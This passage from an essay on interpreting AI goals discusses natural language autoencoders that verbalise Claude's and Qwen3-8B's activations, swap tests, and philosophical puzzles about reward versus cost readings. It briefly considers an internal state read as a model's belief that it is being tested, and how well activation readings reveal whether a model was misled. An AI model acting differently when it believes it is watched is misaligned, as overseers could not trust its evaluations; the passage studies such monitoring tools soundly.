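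However, as with vec2vec, a round trip can succeed even if the translation is wrong. If the verbaliser always swapped "rabbit" and "mouse", the reconstructor could learn to switch them back. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a description may identify an activation without saying what it does. The reward also doesn't require readable English. The developers got readable English by first training both models on summaries written by the language model Claude, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

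Swaps are a better check. In one test that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned this. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to work out the corresponding change in the activations, and applied it. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. So the activations described as being about a rabbit did affect Claude's choice of word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar check to a different method, swapping the source activations to see whether the method's ranking of concepts changes.

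Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests reveal causes, but not that they reveal beliefs. A state described as a model's belief that it is being tested might only register that the prompt looks artificial. The state would respond to the same changes either way.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests how useful the descriptions are by asking a small model, Qwen3-8B, for facts such as a blogger's age or the period of a book. The model usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the activations held information missing from the model's answers based on the text.

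A second test is closer to what a system wants. The model answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to determine, from a description of the activations, whether the mark had misled the model. Scores barely improved after early training, even with better versions of the method.

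They suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite an earlier finding that several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This matters because the interpretations that engineers most need to tell apart differ in what they predict the system would do in new circumstances.

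### Which readings survive?

Internal evidence can rule out some readings that fit all the behaviour seen so far. For example, reading the rabbit-managing agent's program would show whether the agent had been counting rabbits, adding up their lifespans or using a table with no entry for a five-year rabbit. Similarly, swaps could show that our robot compares scores for different actions and changes its choice when the scores change. That would rule out a planner that waters plants whatever the reward is.

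The reading that reverses both the goal and the planner is harder to exclude. Suppose the robot computes a number for each action and picks the action with the lowest. We could read the number as a reward and the robot as choosing badly, or the number as a cost and the robot as choosing well. Allowing only linear maps doesn't rule out either reading, because multiplying by −1 is linear. The use principle favours reading the number as a cost, but only on the assumption, close to Lewis's requirement of rationalisation, that a system wants what it brings about. Still, an engineer who has seen both the number and the rule for choosing knows to change the sign before copying the number into a robot that picks the highest.

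Quine could accept that copying parts of one program into another machine matters without changing his view of meaning. Two programs may behave alike in every situation yet contain parts that behave differently when engineers put them into another machine. Quine never had to consider this for villagers, because nobody transplants part of one person's brain into another person.

Neither internal tests nor behavioural tests can rule out interpretations that differ only by a proxy function. But no engineer needs to choose between them, because the robot and anything built from its parts would act the same way under both.

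The remaining question is whether the robot waters plastic plants by mistake. If the engineers find that it tells living plants from plastic ones and waters both, they can rule out a mistake. But if a single state covers both kinds and does nothing except trigger watering, the network may not settle the question. When the engineers install a better way of recognising living plants, they have to decide what to connect it to. The robot will stop watering plastic plants if the new mechanism replaces the old input to that state, but will carry on if it feeds a new state and leaves the old state alone.
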